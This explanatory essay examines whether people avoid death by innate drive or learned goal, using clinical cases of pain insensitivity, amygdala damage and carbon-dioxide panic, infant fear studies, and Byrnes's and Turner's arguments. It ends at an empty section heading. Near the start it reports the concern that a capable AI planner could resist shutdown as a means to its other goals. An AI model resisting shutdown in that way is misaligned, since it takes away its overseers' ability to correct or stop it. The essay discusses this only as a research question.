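# Is the human drive to avoid death innate or learned, and what does the answer imply for AI trained by reward?

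## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Self-preservation is the tendency of an organism to act in ways that keep it alive. In humans it ranges from reflexes, such as coughing when water enters the windpipe or pulling a hand off a hot pan, to taking blood-pressure tablets for decades, which makes sense only to someone who knows that people die. It is unclear whether all of this comes from a single survival instinct, as people commonly say. Nobody has to learn to dislike pain, but a newborn has no idea what death is. Perhaps inherited brain circuitry makes the prospect of dying unpleasant in itself, or perhaps people learn what death is and avoid it because it would put an end to everything else they want.

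Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, debated roughly this question in the comments on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, a January 2022 essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The essay discusses reference points for forecasting how future AI systems will behave. Human beings are one such reference point, and the readers disagreed about how far to trust it. Jacob Cannell, who writes on neuroscience and machine learning, thought the comparison was sound because he believed that the brain is mostly a general-purpose learning system and that most human values emerge from its learning. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs modelled on the brain, disagreed. In his view, which he called oversimplified, evolution supplies most of a person's motivations and learning within a lifetime supplies most of their intelligence.

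Byrnes illustrated this with two ways a person might come to want to stay alive. In the first, evolution has given people a reward system that makes them want to live for no further reason. If asked why, such a person can only say that they love being alive. In the second, somebody old, tired and sick refuses to die before finishing a novel. This person wants to live because they have reasoned that finishing the book requires some more years.

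Cannell replied that this was a bad example because avoiding death is "mostly a learned instrumental goal, not innate". He argued that babies are born without a concept of death but with a general drive towards empowerment, which is roughly the range of futures a creature can bring about by its own actions. Anyone with that drive, he argued, will see death as a terrible outcome once they know what it is. Byrnes conceded the point and changed the example to bodily injury. Pain punishes injury directly, so people plainly have an innate drive to avoid it, but they also avoid injury by reasoning, as when a player turns down a risky outing because there is a big game on Sunday.

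Byrnes's concession settles less than it seems to, because he gave up only an example and kept the distinction it was meant to illustrate. The concession was one line long, and neither he nor Cannell had offered evidence about how children or patients actually regard death. Cannell's premise does not establish his conclusion on its own. Newborns have no concept of sex, yet few people infer that adults come to desire it by working out its advantages. The phrase "learned instrumental goal" also combines two claims, since a goal can be learned without being instrumental.

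AI researchers care about the answer because developers write an AI system's reward function. If the wish to survive comes only from a specific inherited drive, developers can leave that drive out. But if any capable planner discovers that it must keep running to achieve its other goals, a system could resist being switched off even though nobody rewarded it for staying on.

### How a learner comes to have goals

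These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a score. *Reward* is a signal that makes the behaviour or thought before it more likely, or less likely if the signal is negative. Fixed circuitry produces it in an animal, and a training program produces it in an AI system. The *reward function* is the rule that determines when reward arrives and how much. Evolution shaped the human one, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the AI's reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want.

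An *innate drive* is a tendency to seek or avoid something because the inherited reward function rewards or punishes it. A *goal* is an outcome that an agent represents and plans towards. For example, many people have the goal of getting out of debt, but the inherited reward function contains nothing specific to debt. Much of the confusion about death comes from conflating drives with goals.

Byrnes gives an account of how a creature gets from one to the other in "Two subsystems", part 3 of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised January 2026). On his account, more than nine tenths of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, is a learning system that starts with no knowledge and at first produces useless output. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, has circuitry specified by the genome and, among other things, sends reward signals to the learning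 system. The learning system builds a *world model*, a representation of how things are and what actions lead to. It builds most of this model by predicting what the brain will see or hear next and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong.

A child who has never eaten a mango may have a world model that includes what mangoes look like and which stall sells them, but she has no particular wish for one. When she first bites into one, taste signals reach the fixed circuitry, which responds to the sweetness with reward. The learning system then raises its estimate of the *value* of situations that lead to eating a mango. Value here means the total future reward the system predicts from a situation, with later reward usually counting for less. The next day, the thought of a mango appeals to her, and a plan to walk to the stall appeals more because it makes getting a mango likelier. She now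 has a goal that required both her genes, which supplied the response to sweetness, and her experience, which taught her about the mango and the stall.

In this picture, a world model by itself contains no preferences, and two of Byrnes's examples show how much a program's behavior depends on its reward function. The same learning program can become very good at chess or at Go, depending on its reward and data. If a programmer fixed the reward of MuZero, a program that learned several board and video games, at zero in every situation, it would keep making random moves forever.

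Byrnes names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably deny that the cortex starts from scratch. If they are right, the genome may build more content into the world model than he allows. Either way, a reward function is different from the goals that develop under it.

It does, however, change the question about death. If every human goal grows out of inherited reward and experience together, the answer to "innate or learned?" is always "both". Cannell's own position has an innate root, the general drive towards empowerment. A more useful question is whether anything in the inherited reward function responds to death itself or the prospect of it, in addition to pain, breathlessness and the like.

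### Origin and role

"Innate" and "learned" describe where a motivation came from, while "terminal" and "instrumental" describe its role among the things a person wants now. A *terminal goal* is wanted for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is wanted only because it helps the person reach another goal, and it should lapse once it stops helping. Origin and role are separate, so there are four combinations to consider.

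The desire for relief from a toothache is innate, and it is terminal because the sufferer wants the pain to stop for its own sake. The desire to catch the 8.15 train is learned, since nobody is born with it. It is also instrumental, because the passenger stops wanting the train on hearing that the meeting is cancelled.

Love of a particular person or place is both learned and terminal. A woman who wants to see her brother again wants it for its own sake, and an equally amusing substitute would not do. Byrnes observes that evolution could not have produced a hardwired detector for the smell of one specific tree, because such a pattern is too particular to one life, and the same holds for one specific brother or valley. Innate drives surely helped her form the attachment, but she had to learn whom to love. Evidence that people learn to avoid death therefore does not show that they avoid it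 merely as a means to something else.

The remaining combination, a drive that is both innate and instrumental, probably does not exist. To want something as a means, a person has to believe that it leads to something else, and such beliefs come from experience.

The same behaviour can have either role. In an earlier post, *Value loading in the human brain*, Byrnes considers a robot that recharges its battery when the charge runs low. Its designers could give it a built-in drive to recharge, or they could leave that drive out and let it recharge because it needs a charged battery to do its job. He prefers the second design for powerful robots because he does not want them to have motives beyond the ones their supervisors intend. An observer who saw only the robot at its charging point could not tell which design it had. Byrnes also thinks that a brain-like AI needs an innate curiosity drive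 early in its training, when it knows nothing, but could later do without one because it would have learned that looking for new information is useful.

To tell an end from a means, one has to look at cases where the behaviour no longer brings a benefit. Byrnes used this test in the same thread under *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, with revenge as his example. People sometimes pursue revenge even though it wrecks everything else they care about, and he took this as a sign that the desire doesn't rest on calculating its benefits. Cannell answered that revenge is simply planning under the influence of anger. He took both anger and the capacity to plan to be innate, and saw no need for a separate drive for revenge. Both explanations fit how vengeful people behave, so the test can show that a motive is more than a means without settling how specific its innate part is. This limits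 the test's usefulness for explaining the fear of death.

### What helped ancestors and what a person wants

What evolution favours is also distinct from what people desire. Evolution favours creatures that survive, as far as survival helps them reproduce, but it does not follow that evolution must have given people a desire to survive. That inference is perhaps the most common argument for a survival instinct.

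Fear of heights, for example, spread through the population because it is useful to genes, but that usefulness is no part of what a frightened person wants. Byrnes lists this fear among the reactions he takes to be hardwired, with a circuit that detects the sensory signs of leaning over a precipice and responds with an aversive signal. The circuit is useful to genes because people who keep back from cliffs leave more descendants. But someone who steps back from the railing of a tall building is not thinking about descendants, and may not be thinking about dying. They dislike the edge, and many would dislike it just as much behind a sheet of glass they know to be safe.

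In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests that many systems have two levels of optimisation. A slow outer process learns from final results such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive failure. It shapes and limits a fast inner process, which learns from quicker signals that can be misleading. Only the outer process can learn from a death, because the person who died has no later behaviour left to change, unlike a child who has been burnt. Over many generations, deaths alter which reward functions exist. Within a single life, any lesson about death has to come from warning signs, other people's deaths or thought.

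*Using Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation in RL to Model Learning Across Development* (2024) builds the two levels into an artificial agent. One learner works across lifetimes and supplies the agent with intrinsic motivation, and another learns from external reward within a single lifetime. The agent explores at first and later settles into habits, much as animals do as they grow up. The model deals with exploration, not survival, so it is no evidence about fear of death. It does show that selection over lifetimes can give an individual a motive whose long-run purpose the individual never represents.

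Evolution could therefore have kept people alive without giving them any desire to live. Pain, hunger, breathlessness and a dislike of steep drops, combined with intelligence, might have been enough. Finding out whether evolution did more than that requires evidence about the brain, because survival is useful either way.

### Five possible answers

People might avoid death only because of built-in alarms. A *built-in alarm* is an innate aversive response to a detectable sign of danger, such as tissue damage or rising carbon dioxide in the blood. If this explanation is right, people have no separate aversion to death, and what looks like one is the sum of the alarms. Dangers that set off no alarm provide a test. Carbon monoxide has no smell and can kill a sleeper without waking them, so people with only built-in alarms should be indifferent to it even after they understand what it does. But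 people buy carbon monoxide detectors, and on that evidence alarms do not account for all self-preservation, though they may account for much of it.

A *built-in fear of death* is the hypothesis that inherited circuitry punishes the thought or prospect of death as such, whatever form the death takes. If this is right, the fear should appear about as soon as a child understands what death is, without frightening lessons, and in much the same form whatever the child's upbringing. It should also depend fairly little on how much a person has left to live for. Someone with no plans or attachments would still fear a painless death.

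If staying alive is a means to other goals, as Cannell holds and the novelist illustrates, the wish to live should instead strengthen when a person has more to do or more people to look after, and weaken as those reasons fall away. Once the novel is published and no other goal has replaced it, the novelist should not much mind dying. The wish should also be weaker if someone else could finish the work. A parent who was certain that their children would do equally well without them would have one fewer reason to go on living.

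Staying alive could also be a *learned end*, a terminal goal that a person acquires during their lifetime, often one that began as a means. Some people, for example, first want money for what it buys and later want it for itself. Someone who had come to value survival this way would still want to live after the original reasons had gone, unlike someone who valued it only as a means. An adult with a learned end would behave the same way as one with a built-in fear, so telling the two apart requires looking at how the drive developed. A learned end should be missing or weak at first, grow with years of treating survival as useful, and vary with the life the person has led.

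Last, the aversion could be a *copied goal*, meaning a goal, or behaviour that only looks like one, that the learner has picked up from other people or from text. For example, a child may say solemnly that dying is terrible while still supposing that the dead get hungry. If the aversion is copied, a learner should be calm about death when the adults or books around it treat death calmly, and a learner that would lose nothing by dying could still show the behaviour.

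Several of these can be true of one person at once. A swimmer caught in a strong current feels her lungs burn, which is an alarm. If she thinks of getting back to her daughter on the beach, survival is a means. She may also want to live as an end in itself, and she may have learned some of her horror of drowning from films. All of these push her towards the shore, so an onlooker can't tell from her swimming how much each contributes. To measure that, researchers need people or machines that lack one of these sources but still have the others.

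## Pain, suffocation and other built-in alarms

A few people have never felt pain. They can learn that fire and broken glass cause injury, and they have the usual reasons for wanting to stay alive, so their injuries roughly show how much protection pain provides beyond knowledge of danger.

Nociceptors are nerve endings in the skin, joints and other tissues that respond to strong pressure, extreme heat or cold, and chemicals that leak from injured cells. Their signals go first to the spinal cord, where a short reflex circuit can pull a hand off a hot pan before the person feels anything. The signals then travel up through the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to several regions of the cortex. The person then feels a burning pain in the thumb that touched the pan and badly wants it to stop.

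Much of this depends on Nav1.7, a protein channel that lets sodium into nerve cells and so helps them fire. It is especially common in nociceptors. As *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain* explains, people whose mutations disable the channel feel no pain and often have a poor sense of smell, while mutations that make it overactive cause attacks of extreme pain. A change in one gene can therefore abolish or intensify pain, whatever the person has learned, which makes this a very clear case of an innate drive.

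The feeling of a burn can be separated from the wish for it to stop. Patients on morphine sometimes report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Pierre Rainville and colleagues (1997) used hypnotic suggestion to make painfully hot water seem more or less unpleasant to healthy volunteers, while the pain felt about equally intense. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose and fell with the unpleasantness, but activity in the region that maps touch did not.

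Pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, is a more drastic separation. The damage is often to the insula, a fold of cortex involved in sensing the state of the body. Patients say they feel pain, and they can tell a prick from a pinch, but they do not pull away and may even smile. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients in 1988. These patients are usually thought to feel pain without finding it unpleasant.

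The philosopher Colin Klein disputes that reading in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015). Asymbolic patients also tend not to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain, and he concludes that they have lost a general capacity to care about their own bodies. If he is right, people have something closer to a survival instinct than to a collection of separate alarms. But the patients were adults when they lost this concern, so we can't tell from their cases whether they had inherited it or learned it through years of being hurt. The concern is also about damage to the body, which a person can care about without having any view about death.

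### Growing up without pain

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a clinical report on a Bedouin family, describes three girls of normal intelligence, aged 15, 5 and 3, who had the same father. They could feel a light touch and a pinprick, but were not troubled when doctors squeezed their fingertips or Achilles tendons hard. All three had scars from old burns and had lost the tips of their tongues by repeatedly biting them. One girl's broken shin was noticed only because she limped, and another's broken shoulder only because it swelled.

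Other families show a similar pattern. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with mutations in a different gene. All five had been unable to feel pain normally since birth, but doctors did not recognise the condition in any of them until after the age of three, by which time a child has usually had many chances to get hurt.

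These injuries can shorten lives, according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, but it is hard to say by how much. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* gives the most alarming figure, based on older observations, of nearly 20 per cent mortality before the age of three in one form of the condition. Children with that form also cannot sweat properly, and overheating can kill them, so the figure overstates the danger of being unable to feel pain. Some related disorders also cause severe intellectual disability, according to *Guided growth in the correction of knee deformity*, and that makes it harder for a child to learn caution by any means.

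Survival has improved with early diagnosis and close supervision. In another report titled *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024) also say that careful medical attention can lengthen patients' lives. For a small child, then, other people's vigilance can replace some of the protection that pain would have given.

It is less clear whether an adult's own reasoning can replace pain, and most of the evidence is anecdotal. In *The Challenge of Pain* (1982), Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall retell the case of Miss C., a bright Canadian student who had never felt pain. As a child she was badly burnt when she knelt on a hot radiator. As an adult she knew that her body was vulnerable, but she still developed severe joint damage and died of infections at 29. Her doctors blamed the joint damage partly on her failure to shift her weight when standing or to turn over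 in her sleep. Slight discomfort makes other people do this without thinking, even when they are asleep and cannot reason about it.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build an artificial substitute for pain for patients who had lost feeling in their hands or feet, mostly through leprosy. *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), which he wrote with Philip Yancey, describes the attempt. His team made pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light when the wearer was in danger of injury. Patients understood the warnings but often ignored them when busy. The team then switched to an electric shock on a part of the body that could still feel. This worked better until patients began turning the device off whenever they wanted to finish something it would have interrupted.

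Brand's patients had the information that pain conveys and a good reason to act on it, but they still got hurt. This is evidence against the idea that people keep themselves intact mainly by working out the consequences. It is weaker evidence about death. Someone who ignores a warning light to finish tightening a screw is risking a blister, and may be quite unlike someone who ignores a cancer diagnosis. Knowing whether people who have never felt pain fear death less than others do would be more informative, but the clinical literature is mostly about injuries, genes and treatment.

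### Panic in people without an amygdala

Another rare condition removes much of a person's fear but does not affect pain. An American woman known to researchers as S.M. has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic illness that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Many scientists had regarded the amygdala as the brain's fear centre. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her.

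They took her to an exotic pet shop, though she had told them for years that she hated and tried to avoid snakes. She held one for more than three minutes and asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous ones. Her fear never rose above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers down dark corridors and scared a costumed actor with a poke in the head. Horror films entertained her, but she remarked that most people would probably find them frightening, so she understood what fear was and when to expect it.

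Outside the laboratory, attackers had threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and she had nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembered feeling upset and angry but said she had not felt afraid. Over three years she also completed questionnaires on fear, including fear of dying, and her scores stayed close to the minimum.

S.M.'s case bears on whether the fear of death is built in. She has normal intelligence and knows what guns do. If people inherit circuitry that punishes the prospect of death, and it works without the amygdala, a gun pointed at her should have frightened her. Apparently it did not, so either people have no such circuitry or it depends on the amygdala. Her anger suggests that she still minded what was happening to her. A person can presumably want to stay alive without feeling afraid.

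The researchers next tried a threat from inside the body. When breathing fails, carbon dioxide builds up and makes the blood more acidic. The psychiatrist Donald Klein proposed that people have an evolved suffocation monitor that responds to these changes (summarised in *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model*). Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) tested his hypothesis on S.M. and on A.M. and B.G., identical twins with the same disease (*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*). Each woman took a deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide through a mask. Laboratories often use this mixture to cause brief panic, and The Scientist's *Scaring Those Who Have No Fear* notes that it posed no real danger.

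The team expected the women to stay calm because one of its members, John Wemmie, had found that in mice the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide. But within seconds, S.M. was waving at the mask and crying for help. Jarrett (2013), in *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala*, reports that her body went rigid after the researchers took the mask off, and that she took about half a minute to begin to calm down and let go of the experimenter's hand. The twins also panicked. All three women said the feeling was new to them, and they panicked again when the team repeated the test. Ordinary air from the same apparatus had no effect on them.

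Of 12 healthy volunteers who breathed the mixture, only three panicked. Those three reported about as much fear as the patients did and had similar physical reactions. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up just before they inhaled. The patients showed no sign of worry beforehand. People seem to need the amygdala to dread inhaling the gas, but not to panic after they inhale it.

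The researchers suggested that a healthy amygdala may restrain panic, since all the patients panicked and most of the volunteers did not. Three patients are weak evidence for this. If panic had nothing to do with the amygdala, the chance that all three would be among the six of 15 participants who panicked would be about 1 in 23. Two of the patients are identical twins, so even that figure overstates the evidence. The more basic finding, that someone can panic without an amygdala, doesn't depend on the comparison.

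All three patients said in interviews afterwards that they had been scared of suffocating and dying, as Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) reports. For S.M. this was the first fear since childhood. Inherited circuitry may have produced the fear without supplying the idea of dying, since the women were adults who already knew that suffocation kills. Rats also freeze or try to escape when they breathe carbon dioxide, as *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* describes, and they presumably have no concept of death. S.M.'s own account, in WGBH's *what makes you feel fear* (2013), suggests that her terror came before she understood what was happening: "Panic mostly, 'cause I didn't know what the hell was going on."

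Studies of people with intact brains help show what sets off this alarm. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) gave 64 healthy people four gas mixtures to inhale, one of them plain air, without telling them which was which. More carbon dioxide produced more distress, and older people were less sensitive to it. In other experiments, volunteers became anxious on a mixture with much less carbon dioxide and a normal amount of oxygen, so the alarm must have been responding to the carbon dioxide.

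Other internal signals can also trigger panic. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug that acts like adrenaline and makes the heart pound. B.G. panicked and rated her breathlessness at 10 out of 10. A.M.'s heart responded normally and she became somewhat anxious, but she felt no breathlessness and did not panic. The contrast suggests that feeling short of breath contributes to panic, but it can't be enough by itself, because all 15 comparison subjects felt more breathless on the drug and only four panicked.

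### Heights, snakes, spiders and looming objects

Pain and suffocation begin inside the body. The evidence that evolution also gave us fears of particular things outside the body is weaker than many people assume.

Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published the classic experiment on heights, *The "Visual Cliff"*, in 1960. They built a table topped with strong glass. A chequered pattern lay directly under one half of the glass and far below the other half, so that the surface seemed to fall away. They placed 36 babies, aged 6 to 14 months, on a board across the middle and had their mothers call to them from either side. Twenty-seven babies left the board. All 27 crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crawled over the apparent drop.

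Newly hatched chicks and day-old goats avoided the deep side too, so in those species the avoidance is innate. But Gibson and Walk could only test babies who were old enough to crawl, and those babies had already had months to learn it.

Joseph Campos and colleagues tested younger babies by lowering them towards the glass and recording their heart rates. Babies who could not yet crawl had slower heartbeats over the deep side, usually a sign of interest. After some weeks of crawling, babies' hearts sped up instead, which is consistent with wariness. In work that Campos published with Bennett Bertenthal and Rosanne Kermoian in 1992, babies who could not crawl but had moved around in wheeled walkers reacted like crawlers. Moving around seems to teach babies to be wary of drops.

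Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph, in *Fear in Infancy* (2019), doubt that babies who avoid a drop are afraid of it. They point out that these babies often look cheerful as they peer over the edge or pat the glass over the drop. Adolph had also tested babies at the edge of real gaps, with an adult ready to catch them. Babies who had just learned to crawl judged the gaps well while sitting, a posture they had mastered, but tried to crawl across gaps that were far too wide. If they had acquired a fear of heights, it should have held them back in both postures. It seems more likely that they were learning what their bodies could do.

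Richie Poulton and colleagues (1998) used records from a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand, to check whether people who fear heights had been frightened by bad falls. Eighteen-year-olds who feared heights had, if anything, had fewer serious falls in childhood than those who didn't. This is consistent with an innate fear, but it could also be that cautious children fall less often. Human babies pay attention to depth before they can crawl, and begin to avoid drops as they gain experience. Byrnes's claim that the fear itself is hardwired may be true of some people, but these studies do not establish it.

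For snakes and spiders, too, the evidence for innate attention is stronger than the evidence for innate fear. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues (2017) found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of snakes and spiders than at pictures of fish and flowers. Wider pupils indicate arousal, which could be fear or interest. Judy DeLoache and LoBue (2009) showed babies films of snakes and of other animals. The babies looked longer at the snakes when a frightened voice accompanied the films, but showed no sign of fearing them.

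Babies may nonetheless learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers, as monkeys do. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1989) showed edited videos to laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. In the videos, another monkey appeared to be terrified of either a toy snake or artificial flowers. The viewers became afraid of the snake but not of the flowers. They had inherited a readiness to learn to fear snakes, but they still needed to see a frightened monkey to learn it.

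The strongest case concerns looming objects, which grow rapidly in the field of view as if about to hit the observer. Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister (2013) showed mice an expanding dark disc overhead, roughly what a diving hawk would look like. Without any practice, the mice ran for shelter or froze. Human babies a few weeks old blink when an object looms, and William Ball and Edward Tronick reported in 1971 that they also pull back their heads. Albert Yonas and colleagues later argued that the head movement might come from babies following the object's rising upper edge with their eyes. That objection is weaker against the blink. So mice have an innate defensive response to looming, and humans have at least a protective reflex that appears very early, though a blink is poor evidence of fear and no evidence that a baby expects to die.

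### Alarms without danger and danger without alarms

Each of these reactions depends on something that nerve cells can detect directly, such as heat, acid blood or a spreading dark shape. None requires information about whether the creature is likely to die. The alarms are useful because the detectable sign and the danger usually occur together, but either can occur without the other.

A dentist's drill hurts even though the patient has paid for it and expects to be healthier afterwards. Knowing this helps her sit still but doesn't stop the pain, so the dentist gives her an anaesthetic. Chilli peppers burn because one of their ingredients activates the nerve endings that respond to damaging heat. In the carbon dioxide experiments, too, some volunteers were terrified even though they were safe throughout.

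The opposite mismatch, too little oxygen without a buildup of carbon dioxide, is more dangerous. For most of human history, nearly anything that deprived a person of oxygen also caused carbon dioxide to build up, so an alarm for carbon dioxide worked for both. But a pilot whose cabin loses pressure at high altitude keeps breathing out carbon dioxide while taking in too little oxygen. The body detects the shortage and breathes faster, but the pilot may feel little distress, or even feel cheerful, while losing the ability to think clearly. Air forces therefore train crews under supervision to recognise their own early symptoms.

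In 2005 the cabin of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus failed to pressurise after take-off. The pilots mistook the warning horn for a different warning that used the same sound. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died. Nothing about the accident suggests that the pilots cared less than anyone else about living, but their inherited alarms gave them no urgent reason to reach for a mask.

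Other crews put their masks on in response to an instrument warning even though they feel well, much as people buy carbon monoxide detectors. The lack of an inherited alarm may explain why crews need so much training to do this reliably.

### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes's model of the brain may explain why innate alarms respond to such simple signs. In his account, the brain has a large Learning Subsystem and a smaller, inherited Steering Subsystem, each with its own access to the senses. The visual cortex belongs to the Learning Subsystem and develops its categories from experience, so the genome can't specify in advance which of its cells will come to represent a hawk. But the midbrain has a cruder visual system, the superior colliculus, where the genome can build a detector for expanding dark shapes and connect it to circuits for running away.

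No animal can learn from its own death, so rewards also had to evolve for things that come before it. An essay in Asterisk magazine on Byrnes's theory gives warmth, food, play and company as examples.

S.M.'s case fits this picture fairly well. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning system. Her cortex could recognise a snake, and her brainstem could evidently still produce terror, but the damage had cut a connection between them. Feinstein and colleagues proposed such a disconnection in 2011 and predicted that alarms from inside the body might bypass it. But S.M. also tried to touch a tarantula in the pet shop, which is harder to reconcile with a brainstem detector that can produce fear of spiders on its own. Such a detector may need the amygdala to pass on its signal, or people may not have one.

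The most direct biological support for the division comes from counting types of brain cell. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort millions of cells by their active genes. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but relatively few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain far fewer neurons of many more types. Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system grows by adding copies of the same machinery, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network, whereas each inherited reflex or drive needs its own special circuitry. They also cite experiments on rodents in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, nausea, itch or the urge to breathe.

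The cell counts are much better established than the theory they are meant to support. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to work together to keep food out of the windpipe. A brainstem that manages this, along with breathing and body temperature, would need many specialised cells even if it never sent a reward signal. A uniform cortex also need not be blank. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so they did not arrive at the division independently. Even the sympathetic essay in Asterisk describes his theory as "far from validated in its details".

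Chen and Macosko's own list of innate aversions also complicates any argument that death is too abstract for inherited circuitry to punish. The list includes loneliness and embarrassment alongside pain, hunger, itch and bitter tastes. Embarrassment has no sense organ, and to feel it a person has to grasp what other people think of them, which is hardly simpler than grasping that they will die. If genes can make it painful to believe that others think badly of us, the lack of a sense organ for death does not by itself rule out a built-in fear of it.

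## Can genes make the idea of death frightening?

Genes can connect a heat-sensitive nerve to a circuit for distress because both grow in much the same place in everyone. It is harder to see how genes could connect that circuit to an idea. In 2022 Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that genes cannot directly connect it to the idea of death.

He came to this conclusion while considering a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want an AI system to care about trees. The system will probably learn what a tree is during training, and the engineers would like to write a program beforehand that finds this concept in the trained network and gives reward whenever the system expects more trees. But before training, nobody can tell which of the network's connections will represent trees, or how. Turner thought the same difficulty applied to evolution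 and the human brain, since a child's genes are set before the child learns anything.

### Turner's argument

His reasoning about death has four premises:

1. Nobody can fear death as such without a concept of death.
2. People have to learn this concept.
3. The brain cells that come to represent it vary from person to person, and their location is unpredictable before birth.
4. Genes can wire an inherited circuit only to cells in a predictable location.

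If all four are true, genes cannot build a circuit that produces fear when, and only when, a person thinks about death. Such a circuit is what Turner means by a direct link. He accepts that genes influence every adult concept indirectly, much as engineers influence what a network learns by choosing its training method and data.

Fearing death as such requires a concept of death. A diver who panics because carbon dioxide is building up in her blood doesn't need that concept, but she fears suffocation rather than death itself. It is hard to deny that people learn the concept, given how little a newborn understands.

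Byrnes agrees with Turner that the location of the concept of death in the brain is unpredictable. To illustrate the problem, he gives a deliberately implausible example in which the concept always involves the same numbered cells in the temporal lobe, including 89,642 and 976,387, and genes wire those cells to the brain's fear circuits. He accepts that most people may store the concept in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to the millimetre. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and people's ideas of death differ too much for the same few cells to represent it in everyone.

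Turner does accept that people could inherit a sensory circuit, such as one that detects cute faces, because the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in the same place in everybody.

A circuit might conceivably find a concept by its position relative to other concepts. The visual cortex detects edges in one area and shapes in another, and the concept of a person might reliably form at some fixed distance from both. Turner replied that people born blind use their visual cortex for other things, so their concept of a person should form somewhere else. A circuit that relied on the usual layout would miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. One of his readers objected that changing the brain's anatomy need not change how its concepts relate to each other. That seems right, so Turner's reply is stronger against a circuit that relies on physical position than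 against one that somehow follows a pattern of connections.

Another reader disputed the premise that genes need a predictable location. Genes might instead encode a few examples of a concept, and the developing brain could search for whichever cells respond most strongly to all of them. For death, the examples could be that it tends to follow serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. A rough match would be enough. Someone who believes in ghosts still has a suitable concept of death as long as they don't want a lion to kill them.

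Turner answered that people also have to learn about illness, unconsciousness and powerlessness, so the circuit would face the same problem with each of them. He compared such a scheme to proposals for aligning AI that sound reasonable until somebody tries them, but he did not claim it was impossible. His answer is less convincing about pain, because pain signals arrive at a predictable place, and the most promising explanations of an indirect link start from there.

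The size of the genome is a weaker argument against an innate fear of death. Byrnes points out that people have roughly 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, so genes cannot specify most connections one by one. But a fear of death might need only a few extra connections, which the genome has room to encode. The difficulty is specifying which brain cells those connections should join.

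### How confident Turner was

Turner initially thought there was less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting when someone is thinking about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI alignment researcher, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 8 per cent. He lowered that estimate to 3 per cent at the end of August 2022.

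The last change came partly from a 1950s argument about chickens. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz regarded pecking as innate because chicks do it almost as soon as they hatch. Daniel Lehrman objected, citing research by Zing-Yang Kuo, that pecking develops from movements the embryo makes inside the egg. Lehrman thought that calling pecking innate only discouraged people from finding out how it develops. Turner took this as a sign that evolution hardwires less than it appears to. This is rather weak evidence, because practically every healthy chick ends up pecking, however indirectly the behavior develops.

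None of these numbers is the probability that people have a built-in fear of death. It is consistent to think that genes are very unlikely to reach several abstract concepts but somewhat more likely to reach one, and death would be a strong candidate because so much depends on avoiding it. However, evolution may not have had long to produce a circuit that detects the concept of death. Turner was willing to believe that chimpanzees and a few other animals understand death, but he thought that an animal could grieve without understanding it. If the concept is nearly unique to humans, any such circuit must be far more recent than the circuits for pain.

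Turner also drew a consequence for AI. He argued that at least one of three things must be true:

- Engineers can find a way to connect an AI system's motives to concepts it has yet to learn, as genes did with people.
- Genes managed it in some way that engineers cannot copy.
- Genes have no direct access to the great majority of interesting human thoughts.

He believed that genes mostly cannot access a person's concepts. He thought this would be important because people still fairly regularly come to care about their families and their dogs, so something must produce that caring without first finding the concepts. The reader who proposed searching by example thought that genes do have a way to find concepts, but that it accepts rough matches and would become unreliable in an AI whose concepts are very unlike ours.

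### Why dying cannot teach anyone

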